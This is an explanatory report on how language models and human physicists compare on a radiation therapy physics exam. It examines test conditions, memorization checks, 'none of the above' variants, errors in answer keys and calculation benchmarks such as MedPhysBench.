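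This is sound evidence about how these people used these models, but the researchers collected it between August and October 2024, and newer models may ask better follow-up questions or explain their advice more clearly.

A similar experiment with the 100 physics questions would be less informative. An engineer could copy each question into GPT-4 and get roughly GPT-4's score, because the exam's author has already decided which details matter. A more useful experiment would give engineers a situation, such as conflicting machine readings, and let them work out what to ask. The control group should have web access, since engineers without a model would use the web.

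## Did the people and the models sit the same test?

The physicists and GPT-4 answered the same 100 questions in 2023, but under different conditions. Some differences helped the physicists, and others helped GPT-4.

| Condition | Physicists | GPT-4 | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three hours, or 108 seconds per question | No limit | GPT-4, slightly |
| Calculator | A basic one | None | Physicists |
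| Written working | Unrestricted | Forbidden | Physicists |
| Books and web | None | None | Unclear |
| Effort | Volunteers with nothing riding on the score | Does not depend on stakes | GPT-4 |
| Questions at a time | The whole exam | Batches of 20 | Physicists, slightly |
| Instructions | The same exam rules for everyone | Five different wordings | Neither |

The calculator and the freedom to write out working matter mainly for the 17 calculation questions, but effort could affect all 100. The volunteers had nothing to gain from a high score, and Holmes and colleagues don't mention any preparation, though people usually revise for a certification exam. If revision had raised the physicists' average by eight marks, they would have matched GPT-4.

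Physicists can look up a machine tolerance at work, so a closed-book exam doesn't measure everything they can do. But GPT-4 also did much better on the RAPHEX exam when Grandinetti and McBeth gave it reference documents, so the closed-book rule may not favor either side.

Holmes and colleagues sent most models 20 questions at a time, and sent Bard 10 because it couldn't take 20. They repeated the instructions with every batch because this made the models more likely to follow them. Physicists could go back and change an answer if they remembered something later in the exam, but GPT-4 could not. Wang and colleagues later sent each question separately so that one answer couldn't influence the next.

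GPT-4's score varied little across the five prompt wordings, which ranged from a plain announcement of multiple-choice questions to a request to answer like a resident preparing for board exams.

### Why GPT-4 needed to write out its working

Question 28 is about two neighboring radiation fields on a patient's spine, 20 cm and 24 cm long, with the skin 100 cm from the source. The beams widen as they travel, so the therapists have to leave a gap on the skin to make the fields meet 10 cm below it. Each beam spreads toward the other by half its length times the depth, divided by the distance to the source:

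10 × 10 / 100 + 12 × 10 / 100 = 1.0 + 1.2 = 2.2 cm.

The wrong options include 1.0, the result for the first field alone, and 2.0, the result of treating both fields as 20 cm long.

A physicist can write down 1.0 and 1.2 before adding them, but GPT-4 had to give the letter of its answer immediately. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so GPT-4 had to do every step within the computation that produced that letter.

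The physicists' lead on the calculation questions was therefore partly a result of the instructions. But GPT-4 still made mistakes when it could explain its answers. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave it 335 questions without telling it how to answer. Its answers averaged 183 words, but it got only 15 of the 26 calculations right (58%), compared with 83% of the other questions.

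Models such as o1-preview reason before they write the visible answer, so telling them to give only a letter no longer stops them from working through the problem. On calculations, the conditions now favor the model, which can write pages of working, while a physicist has less than two minutes per question.

Reasoning helps more on some kinds of question than on others. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol with reasoning switched on and off. Without reasoning, it scored 2.0 points lower on medical exam questions and 3.2 points lower on difficult diagnostic cases. These questions depend more on medical knowledge than on arithmetic, so the drop might be larger on physics calculations.

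The effect of reasoning also depends on the model. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, which used 655 medical licensing questions, extended reasoning raised the score of Google's MedGemma 27B from 48.1% to 60.3%. The score of the much smaller Gemma-3 1B fell from 28.4% to 21.5% when it was asked to reason step by step, though the drop could be due to chance.

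Comparing an old model with a new one can't isolate the effect of reasoning. On 702 orthopedic exam questions, *Reasoning‐optimised large language models reach near‐expert accuracy on board‐style orthopaedic exams* reports 69.7% for GPT-4 and 93.6% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. But o3 is also two years newer, so its higher score may come from greater medical knowledge.

### From a new exam to a public one

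GPT-4 could not have learned the 100 questions from the published study, because it was tested before the study came out. According to Bertschmann and colleagues, its training data ended in September 2021. That cutoff also makes the overlap with the 2023 RAPHEX exam less worrying, although older copies of the same questions may have been online.

Bertschmann and colleagues chose the 2023 edition of a study guide because it was newer than the models' training data. If the questions really are new, this is a strong safeguard against the models having seen them before, but it won't work for models trained on more recent text.

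Holmes and colleagues published their questions and answer key in April 2023, and the journal version followed in July. Wang and colleagues direct readers to a public copy of the data on GitHub. Any of these could have been in the training data of the five models Wang's team tested in 2024.

The April version prints the key as a single line of 100 letters ahead of the questions. A model would have to match the 67th letter to question 67, which is harder than remembering an answer printed beside its question. But for ten questions, the appendix also prints GPT-4's explanations and chosen answers, including two wrong ones. A model that had memorized this part would have learned a wrong answer to the cylinder question, that the surface dose is 500 centigray. All five later models missed that question at least once, but it is hard enough that they might have missed it anyway.

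### What shuffling can rule out

Wang and colleagues shuffled the answer options five times and used a different version for each attempt. They checked that the correct answers were spread fairly evenly over the letters.

A model that remembered only the letters of the correct answers would score about 25% on an exam with shuffled answer options, so GPT-4o's 90% did not come from remembering letters. But a model may also remember the text of an answer. If it has learned that a Geiger-Muller counter is the right instrument for finding a lost radioactive seed, it can choose that option wherever it appears.

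Wang and colleagues didn't report scores for the exam in its original order. Higher scores on that version would have suggested that some of the models had memorized the answer letters.

Newer models' scores barely change when researchers reorder the options. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, using 15 medical datasets and 23 models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. For the 11 models in their main comparison, average accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points, although between 4.5% and 16.6% of individual answers changed. Subject knowledge and memorized answer text should both keep a model's score steady after shuffling, so a steady score doesn't show which one the model used.

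Changing the numbers in the calculation questions would be a better test of memorization. In the monitor unit question, replacing 1.02 and 0.70 with 1.05 and 0.65 changes the answer from 140 MU to 147 MU. If 140 is still among the options, a model that relies on memory will choose it.

This doesn't work for questions about facts, but researchers can look for signs that a model has seen such questions before. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models only the answer options from 2,576 medical questions and asked them to reconstruct the questions. Another model judged whether each attempt matched the original. The best model reconstructed 26.8% of the questions and the weakest 9.3%.

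On average, the models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct. Some of that difference may come from memory, but easy questions may also be easier to reconstruct. Most of each model's correct answers were to questions it could not reconstruct, so memorized questions probably don't account for most of its score. However, a model may have seen a question even if it can't reconstruct it.

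Some types of question on the physics exam are easier to guess from their answer choices than others. Someone who sees only "protons, neutrons, electrons, positrons" might well guess that the question is about electric charge. But nobody could work out the cylinder question from "1244, 933, 700, 500 centigray", so a model that reconstructed it would almost certainly have seen it before.

### The none-of-the-above test

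Holmes and colleagues also made a version of the exam in which they replaced every correct option with "None of the above choices is the correct answer." A model has to reject all the other options, or work out the answer and notice that it is missing, so it can't answer by matching the question with a familiar phrase.

When GPT-4 could answer only with a letter, it got all 17 calculation questions wrong. Someone guessing at random would get about four right, and would get all 17 wrong less than 1% of the time. So GPT-4 was consistently choosing wrong options rather than guessing at random.

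With explanations, it got 11 of the 17 calculations right (65%), only one fewer than when it explained its answers on the original exam. Its overall score was 55%, compared with about 80% on the original, so nearly all of the 25 lost marks came from the other 83 questions.

Calculations are different because a test-taker can work out the answer without looking at the options. Someone who has calculated a gap of 2.2 cm will see that 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 are all wrong. Question 19 asks which correction a physicist doesn't need when measuring dose under TG-51, and the answer is the scatter correction. Someone who recognizes this can answer the original question, but for the altered version they also have to know that the other three corrections are all necessary. The altered question therefore requires more knowledge as well as more reasoning.

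Wang and colleagues repeated the test with their five newer models and shuffled the position of "None of the above". All five did considerably worse than on the ordinary exam, and o1-preview and GPT-4o did best. Asking the models to explain first and work step by step changed the overall scores of o1-preview and GPT-4o by only about one point, but LLaMA 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved, and Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 24% to 68% on the calculations.

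Gemini was already allowed to reason before this extra instruction was added, but it scored 24%, no better than guessing. A model that is allowed to reason may still not write out enough working to solve the problem.

Neither team gave the altered exam to people, who would notice within a few questions that the answer was always the same. The scores on this version therefore have no human baseline, and we don't know how many marks a physicist unaware of the pattern would lose. Holmes and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 would not detect the pattern, although they gave it up to 20 altered questions at once. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by sending each question separately.

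### "None of the above" is sometimes the wrong answer

Question 33 asks which of five electron energies gives the lowest surface dose relative to the maximum. The answer is 6 MeV (million electronvolts), the lowest energy listed. If "none of the above" replaces 6 MeV, a physicist could reasonably choose 9 MeV, the lowest energy left. At least seven of the 100 questions ask for the highest, lowest or best option. Both teams made this replacement in all 100 questions, so a model may have lost marks for sensible answers.

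In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 medical exam questions from MedQA and replaced the correct answer with "none of the other answers". A clinician checked whether this new option was correct and confirmed it for 68 questions. The researchers then asked six models to reason step by step through both versions of those 68.

Du and colleagues replaced the correct option in 2,382 medical questions, again without letting the models write out their reasoning. Accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models. The table includes three of those models, all six from Bedi and colleagues, and GPT-4's result on the physics exam.

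| Model | Questions | Wrote out reasoning? | Original score | Altered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100 on physics | Yes | about 80% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68 medical | Yes | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 68 medical | Yes | 96% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68 medical | Yes | 88% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68 medical | Yes | 93% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 68 medical | Yes | 85% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68 medical | Yes | 81% | 43% |
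| Qwen3.6-27B | 2,382 medical | No | 79% | 69% |
| Gemma4-31B | 2,382 medical | No | 82% | 66% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 2,382 medical | No | 72% | 51% |

In the study by Bedi and colleagues, the two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least on the 68 questions. GPT-4o lost 37 points on the same questions, although it was one of the two best models on the altered physics exam. How much it loses evidently depends on the questions, so a drop on one exam doesn't predict the drop on another.

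### Memory, poor reasoning or dislike of the option?

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should score about the same on both versions, because the clinical reasoning hasn't changed. They take a drop in score as a sign that the model relies on familiar patterns. But rejecting every wrong option can require more knowledge than recognizing the right one, as the TG-51 question shows, so even a test-taker who reasons well could lose some marks.

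If memorization caused the drop, the drop should mostly disappear on questions no model has seen. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) tested this with MMLU, a large public test covering 57 subjects, and with a Spanish university entrance exam that has never been public. Questions that didn't suit the substitution were removed. On average, the models lost 57% of their original score on MMLU and 50% on the unpublished exam.

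Sánchez Salido and colleagues see the larger drop on the public test as a sign of contamination. It could also come from other differences between the tests, since MMLU includes professional and graduate-level questions. Either way, the models lost half their score on questions they almost certainly hadn't seen, so contamination can explain only a small part of the drop.

Some scores were so low that the models must have been avoiding "none of the above". GPT-3.5's score on the English version of MMLU fell from 66% to 9%, far below chance. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models learn from ordinary exams that this option is common but seldom right. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) found similar behavior on questions about videos. The models gave the option a probability close to zero, and were almost as confident in a wrong answer as they had been when the right one was available.

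A person with the same experience of exams would also have good reason to avoid "none of the above". Suppose a test-taker has narrowed a question down to one listed option and "none of the above", and that in past exams the listed option was right nine times as often. If the test-taker then finds a problem with the listed option that makes "none of the above" five times as likely relative to it, the odds still favor the listed option by 9 to 5. If the listed option had been right only three times as often in the past, the odds would favor "none of the above" by 5 to 3, and the test-taker should switch. The same knowledge and reasoning can therefore lead to different answers, depending on how often "none of the above" has been right.

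Models don't always avoid "none of the above", though. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models that choose from a list without writing out their reasoning. When all the other options were random, and so obviously wrong, the models chose "none of the above" 93% to 100% of the time. On a set of legal questions with the original, more plausible wrong options, they chose it only 7% to 37% of the time.

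This helps to explain GPT-4's results on the calculations. Before anyone has worked out the answer, 100, 102 and 160 MU all look possible. GPT-4 tended to avoid "none of the above", but once it had written down 140, the other options were clearly wrong and it usually chose it. Its score of zero was mainly due to the ban on written working, since allowing it to explain would not have fixed a lack of knowledge.

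GPT-4's drop on the other 83 questions is harder to explain. It may have been able to recognize correct answers without being able to rule out the others, or it may have needed strong evidence to choose "none of the above". Some of the altered questions also had a defensible answer other than "none of the above". The published scores can't separate these causes.

### A version that people could take

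Researchers could get a human baseline by making "none of the above" correct only some of the time. On the physics exam, it could replace the correct option in 25 questions and a wrong option in the other 75. It would then be right about as often as any other option, so physicists would have no pattern to notice. Four groups of physicists could take the exam, with "none of the above" correct on a different 25 questions for each. Together, the groups would answer every question both with and without its original correct option, and nobody would see a question twice. A physicist should first remove questions like the one about electron energies.

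The medical question set MetaMedQA already includes both kinds of question, with "none of the above" as the correct answer to 115 of its 1,373 questions. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho found that GPT-6 Sol chose it on 73.9% of those 115, compared with 82.7% accuracy on the whole set. They did not test any doctors on these questions. Similarly low scores from doctors on the 115 would suggest that such questions are hard for everyone, while near-perfect scores would suggest a weakness in the model.

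## How good are the questions and the answer key?

Jiajian Shen, the physicist who wrote the 100-question exam, also decided which answers count as correct. Every score, whether a physicist's or a model's, is the share of answers that match those decisions. Many of the decisions were easy, since nobody disputes that an electric field can't accelerate a neutron, and anyone can look up how often TG-51 requires a calibration in water. But some questions depend on an approximation or on what hospitals usually do. For those, the key reflects one experienced person's judgment, and a test-taker who disagrees for a good reason still loses the mark.

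### Slips in the published text

The details below come from the April 2023 preprint by Holmes and colleagues, and the test-takers may have had a slightly different copy of the questions.

Question 8 is about the hardware an accelerator needs in electron mode. The options are the target, the electron gun, the monitor chamber and the scattering foil, and the key gives the target as the answer. The target is a piece of metal that electrons strike to make X-rays, so a machine that treats with the electrons themselves uses the other three parts but not the target. The key is therefore right only if the question is which part is *not* needed.

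One question is missing the word "not" in text extracted from the preprint's PDF, so three of the options are correct and the key marks the only wrong one. Neighboring questions have lost letters at the starts of lines, so the conversion probably removed the word. The models Wang's team tested seem to have received the question with the "not", because at least one of them chose the keyed answer, the target, in all five attempts. Researchers who copy exam questions from a PDF can easily introduce such errors without noticing.

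The answer key in the same text has only 99 letters for the 100 questions. Question 74 asks how far from the machine a patient 180 cm tall must be for a beam that is 40 cm wide at 100 cm to cover the whole body. The answer is 100 × 180 / 40 = 450 cm, option C, but the 74th letter is A. The answers to questions 73 and 74 are both C, and the key is missing one of them, so the letters for questions 75 to 100 are each one place too early.

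Someone who gave every intended answer would score only 75 against the published answer list, because 25 of the last 27 answers wouldn't match. The physicists' group vote scored 91%, so Holmes and colleagues must have marked the exam with a complete key. The slip mainly affects people who reuse the list.

The questions also contain two smaller errors that are unlikely to mislead a physicist. Question 26 gives the machine's output as 1.02 centigray when it means centigray per MU. One of the wrong options in question 79 breaks off after "about 3.5", probably because of an unescaped percent sign, which makes the typesetting program LaTeX ignore the rest of the line.

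*The Radiation Oncology NLP Database* (2024) includes a public dataset that appears to be the same exam, so uncorrected errors could carry over into other people's tests. It describes every question as requiring a deep understanding of radiation physics, although Holmes and colleagues concluded a year earlier that the exam tests somewhat superficial knowledge.

Professional exams have faulty questions too. *Benchmarking ChatGPT-4 on ACR Radiation Oncology In-Training (TXIT) Exam* (2023) used a 300-question exam that the American College of Radiology wrote for residents. One question had two correct answers, A and B. GPT-3.5 chose A and GPT-4 chose B, but the researchers gave each model only half a mark.

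### When the right answer depends on an assumption

The key to question 67, about the brachytherapy cylinder, treats the source as a long line. The prescription point and the surface are 2 cm and 1.5 cm from the axis, so the surface dose is 700 × (2 / 1.5) ≈ 933 centigray. Treating the source as a single point gives 700 × (2 / 1.5)² ≈ 1,244 centigray, which is also one of the options. In a real treatment, the source stops at a series of points along a limited length, so neither assumption is exact. If it spends equal time at every point along a length L, the dose at a distance r from the middle of the line is proportional to

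arctan(L / 2r) / r.

The arctangent is nearly constant for a very long line, leaving only the 1/r, and close to L / 2r for a very short one, which makes the formula an inverse-square law. For every intermediate length, the surface dose lies between the two options.

| Length over which the source stops | Dose at the surface |
|---|---|
| A single point | 1,244 centigray |
| 3 cm | 1,139 centigray |
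| 5 cm | 1,073 centigray |
| 10 cm | 1,003 centigray |
| Very long | 933 centigray |

The question doesn't state the treated length, which is often only a few centimeters, and below about 4.5 cm the result is closer to 1,244 than to 933. In practice, the source stays longer at the ends of the cylinder, as in the key's correct answer to question 68, and this brings the dose in the middle closer to 933. So the key is defensible, and most physicists would probably recognize that the question intends a line source approximation. But a test-taker who chose 1,244 may have made a poor assumption about the source rather than a mistake in the physics.

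The answer to question 42 depends on local practice. The question is which setting a dosimetrist does not "typically" choose when planning intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), in which software varies the strength of the radiation across each beam. The options are the beam's energy, its angle, its weight (its share of the dose) and the dose limits the software must meet. The keyed answer is the weight, because the software calculates the beam strengths.

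That is sensible, but if a hospital plans every prostate treatment from the same template, the dosimetrist may not choose the energy or the angles either. "Typically" refers to what most hospitals do, but a physicist knows their own hospital best. Asking which setting the software calculates would test the same knowledge without this problem.

### The seven questions that all five models missed

The cylinder question and the IMRT question are among the seven that all five of the 2024 models got wrong at least once.

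| Question | Topic | Keyed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | How KERMA compares with absorbed dose 10 cm deep in water, for a 15-megavolt beam | KERMA is lower |
| 27 | The best wedge for two beams 100° apart | 40° |
| 42 | The setting a dosimetrist doesn't typically choose in IMRT | Beam weight |
| 67 | The dose at the surface of a brachytherapy cylinder | 933 centigray |
| 87 | What radiosurgery doesn't require, compared with ordinary treatment | Higher output accuracy |
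| 95 | How much of the time to assume a nurse station next to the treatment room is occupied | All of it |
| 96 | The order of materials in a treatment room door, from inside to outside | Steel, borated polyethylene, lead |

Wang and colleagues write that only one of these questions involves mathematics and that "the remaining seven" are closely related to clinical knowledge, such as AAPM reports and hands-on experience. There are only six others, and both the wedge and the cylinder questions require a calculation. Question 14 tests textbook theory. KERMA is the energy per unit mass that photons transfer to electrons at a given point. The electrons travel a short distance before depositing that energy, so the dose at 10 cm comes partly from electrons released at shallower depths, where the beam was stronger. This makes the dose slightly higher than the KERMA.

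The clinical explanation fits the other four questions better. Radiosurgery gives a very high dose to a small target in one or a few sessions, and someone who has prepared such treatments knows that this requires thinner CT slices and more precise alignment. The nurse station is a matter of convention, though, and a model could learn it from a document without hospital experience.

Ambiguity could explain some of the misses. Like the cylinder and IMRT questions, the door question is ambiguous, because it leaves out the energy of the machine. High-energy beams produce neutrons, which the borated polyethylene slows down and absorbs. The absorption releases gamma rays, so lead on the outside makes sense. At lower energies there are too few neutrons to worry about, and a door doesn't need the polyethylene. Question 14 says only KERMA, but textbooks usually compare the dose with *collision* KERMA,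 which excludes energy that the electrons later give off as X-rays. Using KERMA instead makes the difference smaller. Nothing is wrong with the wedge question, but each model got it wrong at least once.

A question could also be on this list even if models usually answer it correctly. Suppose each model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly on any attempt, independently of the others. The chance that one model misses it at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%, and the chance that all five models do, which would put the question on the list, is 0.67⁵ ≈ 14%.

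An error in the key would usually leave a clearer pattern, with nearly all 25 answers agreeing on the same other option. Wang and colleagues charted the wrong options that each model chose, so a physicist could look for this pattern. The list also gives a rough upper limit on the number of errors in the key. At least one model matched the key every time on each of the other 93 questions, so probably few of those keys are wrong. The limit is rough because models may have learned a wrong answer from the published key or made the same mistake as its author.

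The physicists' group vote missed nine questions. If several of those are also on the models' list, a physicist should check them first. They might just be hard, but a committee running a certification exam would want to know whether that is the only reason they were missed.

### Why wrong keys matter most near full marks

Suppose that 3% of the answers in a key are wrong. An expert who knows every answer will score about 97%, because the expert loses a mark wherever the key is wrong. Someone who is right 70% of the time loses less, partly because they would have missed some of those questions anyway and will occasionally give the same wrong answer as the key. For four-option questions with mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options, a test-taker who is truly right on a share p of the questions can expect to score

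0.97p + 0.03 × (1 − p) / 3.

| True score | Recorded score | Share of recorded mistakes that are really correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68.2% | 7% |
| 90% | 87.4% | 21% |
| 97% | 94.1% | 49% |
| 99% | 96.0% | 75% |
| 100% | 97.0% | 100% |

Errors in the answer key would account for few of the mistakes recorded for a test-taker as good as the average physicist in the 2023 study, but about half of those recorded for a model that is truly right 97% of the time. Researchers who study such a model's mistakes to find out what it doesn't know would spend much of their time on questions it had answered correctly.

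The same 3% also affects comparisons between high scorers. Correcting one answer in the key can change the gap between two test-takers by two questions, since one may gain a mark while the other loses one. Two corrections could erase o1-preview's three-question lead over the physicists' vote. Erasing GPT-4's eight-point lead over the average physicist would take at least four corrections, all in the physicists' favor, and every physicist would have had to know the correct answers.

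An error rate of 3% is realistic for public test sets. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite earlier work that found an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in ten common machine-learning test sets, and an estimate that 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors.

Their own study used 3,076 questions from four medical sets, and all twelve models in the main comparison missed 107 of them (3.5%). On 94 of the 107, at least eight models gave the same answer, which differed from the one in the key.

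| Question set | Questions | Missed by all twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 12 (0.9%) |
| MedMCQA | 1,000 | 48 (4.8%) |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 42 (8.4%) |
| MedBullets | 303 | 5 (1.7%) |

Some MedMCQA questions have garbled options, such as "All buccal cusp are fo same size" in a question about a molar. In PubMedQA, the answers to many questions depend on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". One question, taken from a study's title, is whether a count of ovarian follicles predicts the outcome of fertility treatment better than age and a hormone level. All twelve models answered "yes", but the answer in the key is "maybe".

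Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that the highest attainable score is about 3.5 points below 100%. This assumes that nobody could match the answer key on any of the 107 questions, but some may only be difficult. They had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, examine the keyed answers, and it classified 65 of the 107 as wrong, outdated or ambiguous. If those 65 are the only questions on which nobody could match the key, the maximum is about 2 points below 100%. No clinician checked these classifications, and models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

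The model also flagged the answer key as doubtful for 60 of the 445 questions on which the four best models disagreed. These 60 matter more for comparisons, because a question that everyone misses lowers all the scores equally. Removing the 125 doubtful questions left the order of the twelve models unchanged, which suggests that the ranking is reliable even if the exact scores aren't.

Scores on a test can also level off well below 100%. On PubMedQA, GPT-4 scored 81.2% in 2023, and the best of the 2026 models scored 81.6%. The same 2026 model beat GPT-4 by more than 8 points on MedQA and 10 on MedMCQA, so disputes over whether an answer should be "yes" or "maybe" may be keeping PubMedQA scores from rising.

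By the same reasoning, a score above the expected ceiling needs an explanation. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, DeepSeek's answers in its expert setting differed from the key on only two of 1,053 questions. They took the key from the practice book and don't report checking it. If 3% of the book's answers were wrong, someone working independently would disagree with the key on about 32 questions. Either the book has almost no errors, which is possible for an official publication, or DeepSeek had learned the book's answers, including the wrong ones. A physicist could test this by looking for errors in the key and checking whether DeepSeek repeats them.

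### MedCalc-Bench: a key written largely by a model

The most thorough audit of a medical answer key examined MedCalc-Bench, which pairs patient notes with questions about medical scores, such as a patient's risk of bleeding. The model has to find the relevant facts in the note and calculate the score. The benchmark covers 55 calculators. For the answer key, GPT-3.5 matched notes with calculators, GPT-4 picked out the facts, and scripts calculated the answers.

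Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, checked the 1,047 test questions in three steps. They first gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each note with its keyed answer and the facts behind it, and asked it to look for errors. Gemini could search the web and checked each question five times. It flagged 279 answers (26.6%) in at least four of the five checks.

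Next, separate runs of the same model calculated each answer from the note alone, without seeing the key. They agreed well enough to produce a new answer for 887 questions. Of these new answers, 220 differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 were that the score can't be calculated from the note. These 286 questions make up 27.3% of the test.

Some of the errors were glaring. GPT-4 had apparently mistaken a hemoglobin value for albumin, giving the patient an impossible albumin level. A script for the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, counted one item twice. Another question applied a correction for high blood sugar to a patient whose blood sugar was low.

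Finally, three physicians on the research team worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed questions, in most cases without seeing either earlier answer. Their answers matched the new ones on 37 questions (74%) and the original ones on 10 (20%). The researchers chose these questions because the two earlier answers differed so much, so the 20% doesn't describe the whole key. But it shows that Gemini was sometimes wrong to reject an answer. If the original answer were right in a fifth of all the flagged cases, the error rate would be about 22% instead of 27%.

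Ye and colleagues think 27.3% is more likely too low than too high, because it counts none of the 160 questions for which the runs gave no consistent answer. Even 22% would be far above the 3% in the example. However, the evidence is limited because only one physician worked on each question, and Gemini did both the audit and the recalculation, so it could have misread the same scoring rule both times.

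The faulty key made models look much worse than they were. Four leading models from early 2026 scored 62% to 70% against the original answers to the 887 questions, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the revised answers. Part of that rise could come from models interpreting the notes the same way as Gemini, which produced most of the revised answers.

Wrong answer keys can also affect new models, because developers use benchmark answers to train them. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, rewarding one for matching the original answers and the other for matching the recalculated ones. Both started at 28% on the 50 questions that physicians had answered. The first rose to about 38% and the second to about 52%.

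Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, audited a later version of the benchmark, whose answers had been corrected, and still found more than 20 errors in the calculators' code. In one, the misspelling "liver_diease" meant that patients with liver disease got no points for it. Some of the errors were older versions of a formula, so an answer key that was right when written can go out of date. The answer to a physics question can also go out of date when the AAPM replaces a report.

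GPT-5.2 then tried the 198 questions, out of 1,100, that a weaker model had missed even when given the formulas, and solved 140. Of the 58 it missed, Krohn-Grimberghe attributes 19 to the answer key or the grading and 29 to the model, and couldn't decide about 10. He estimates that the highest attainable score is between 95% and 97%. A single researcher made these judgments with a lot of help from language models, including GPT-5.2, so they need a clinician's review.

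### What other audits have found

Reviewers of ordinary multiple-choice sets have found similar faults. According to *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025), the answer key for one question gave the glossopharyngeal nerve as the nerve for chewing. The correct answer is the trigeminal nerve, and the medical students who reviewed the questions removed this one. Physicians working on *Medmarks* (2026) found a question about the angle of a dental blade whose four options were only the letters A, B, C and D. They also found questions that referred to a missing heart tracing or to a summary "above" that wasn't there. The physics exam avoids the problem of missing images because none of its questions depends on a picture.

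An answer key is harder to judge when a question is difficult but not obviously faulty. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), clinicians answered 319 MedQA questions. According to the key, a version of GPT-4 had got 80% of these wrong. The clinicians agreed with the key on only 51% to 59% of the 319. On 97 questions, neither of two clinicians chose the key's answer.

Questions that a strong model got wrong are more likely to have wrong keys, so these figures don't apply to MedQA as a whole. The clinicians had also read GPT-4's answer, which was usually wrong according to the key and may have misled them. They had trained in the United Kingdom, while the questions assume American practice. When a clinician disagreed with the key, either could therefore have been wrong, or both could have been right in their own country.

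Reviewers who see the keyed answer first may find reasons to accept it. In *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), clinicians answered each MedQA question and reported any missing information before they saw the key. They then said whether the key changed their answer.

A few physicists who did not help write the 100-question exam could review it the same way in a day or two. They could correct the printed list, add the length of the treated region to the cylinder question and reword the one about dosimetrists. If the researchers still have the original answer sheets, they could rescore the nine physicists and all the models with the revised key without recruiting new test-takers.

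## Does a high exam score predict how well a physicist's work is done?

Physicists at work calculate doses and decide whether other people's calculations or plans are right, without answer options to choose from. Researchers could test whether exam scores predict how well physicists do this work by comparing their scores with the errors they make or miss. But Holmes and colleagues gave their nine physicists only the exam, and the researchers who measured how often physicists catch errors studied different physicists. The evidence about models is more direct because the same model can both calculate and check calculations.

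### Calculations without answer options

MedPhysBench, the calculation test by Nusrat, consists of ten programs that generate problems with new numbers each time. Four of them concern radiation treatment: calibrating a beam under TG-51, calculating monitor units, calculating a brachytherapy dose, and adjusting doses when the number of sessions changes. The others cover medical imaging, radioactive drugs and room shielding. A model must give a number in a correct unit, within 0.5% to 2% of the reference answer depending on the type of problem.

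The monitor unit question in the 2023 exam gives the two factors needed to answer it. The same task takes about 11 steps at the hardest of MedPhysBench's three levels. The model has to work out the effective size of a partly blocked field, interpolate in tables of beam data and apply a correction that isn't stated in the problem.

Nusrat tested 12 models in October 2026, ten of them on 600 calculations and the two most expensive on half of these. Scores ranged from 33.3% for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A test-taker who guessed the same well-chosen answer for every problem of one type and level would pass at most 8% of them, except on the hardest calibration problems, where one answer would pass 29% because the machines' outputs are so similar.

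A model can reach a correct number despite making mistakes, as GPT-4 did on the iodine question. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna got 7 of the 20 hardest calibration problems right, but in four of the seven it made two errors that nearly cancelled out.

### One missing correction

One of the published practice problems shows how a single omission changes a treatment. The prescription is 54 gray in 30 sessions, or 180 centigray per session, from a 6-megavolt beam. The dose goes to the isocenter, the point around which the machine rotates, which is 100 cm from the source. A colleague's worksheet multiplies the machine's output of 1.000 centigray per MU by factors for the field size, the depth, a wedge and a tray. This gives 0.5678 centigray per MU, so the worksheet arrives at

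180 / 0.5678 ≈ 317 MU.

The arithmetic is right, but a factor is missing. The output of 1.000 applies at a depth of 1.5 cm when the surface is 100 cm from the source, so at a distance of 101.5 cm. The isocenter is 1.5 cm closer. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so each MU delivers

(101.5 / 100)² ≈ 1.0302

times as much dose at the isocenter. The correct answer is therefore 317 / 1.0302 ≈ 307.7 MU, and a patient treated with 317 MU would get 3% too much at every session. For beams of higher energy, whose dose peaks deeper, leaving out this inverse-square correction adds up to 6.5%.

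Claude Sonnet 5.5 left it out in 19 of the 20 problems of this kind, while scoring 93.7% on the whole test. Those 19 were half of its 38 mistakes on 600 calculations. If its mistakes had been spread evenly, it would have missed one or two of the 20.

In five of the 19 answers, the model stated that an isocentric treatment needs no inverse-square correction. This is true when the machine's output is specified at the isocenter, but the problems specify it elsewhere. When Nusrat had the model reason for longer, it solved 6 of the 20 problems and left out the correction in the other 14.

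A hospital that wanted help with monitor units would learn more from the 1 out of 20 than from the 93.7%. A physicist with this misconception could also score well above 90% on an exam with only one question about it, but at work the mistake would affect every patient treated at the isocenter. Nusrat cites a real accident with a related cause, in which staff manually repeated a distance correction that the planning system had already applied, and every patient treated isocentrically received too little dose.

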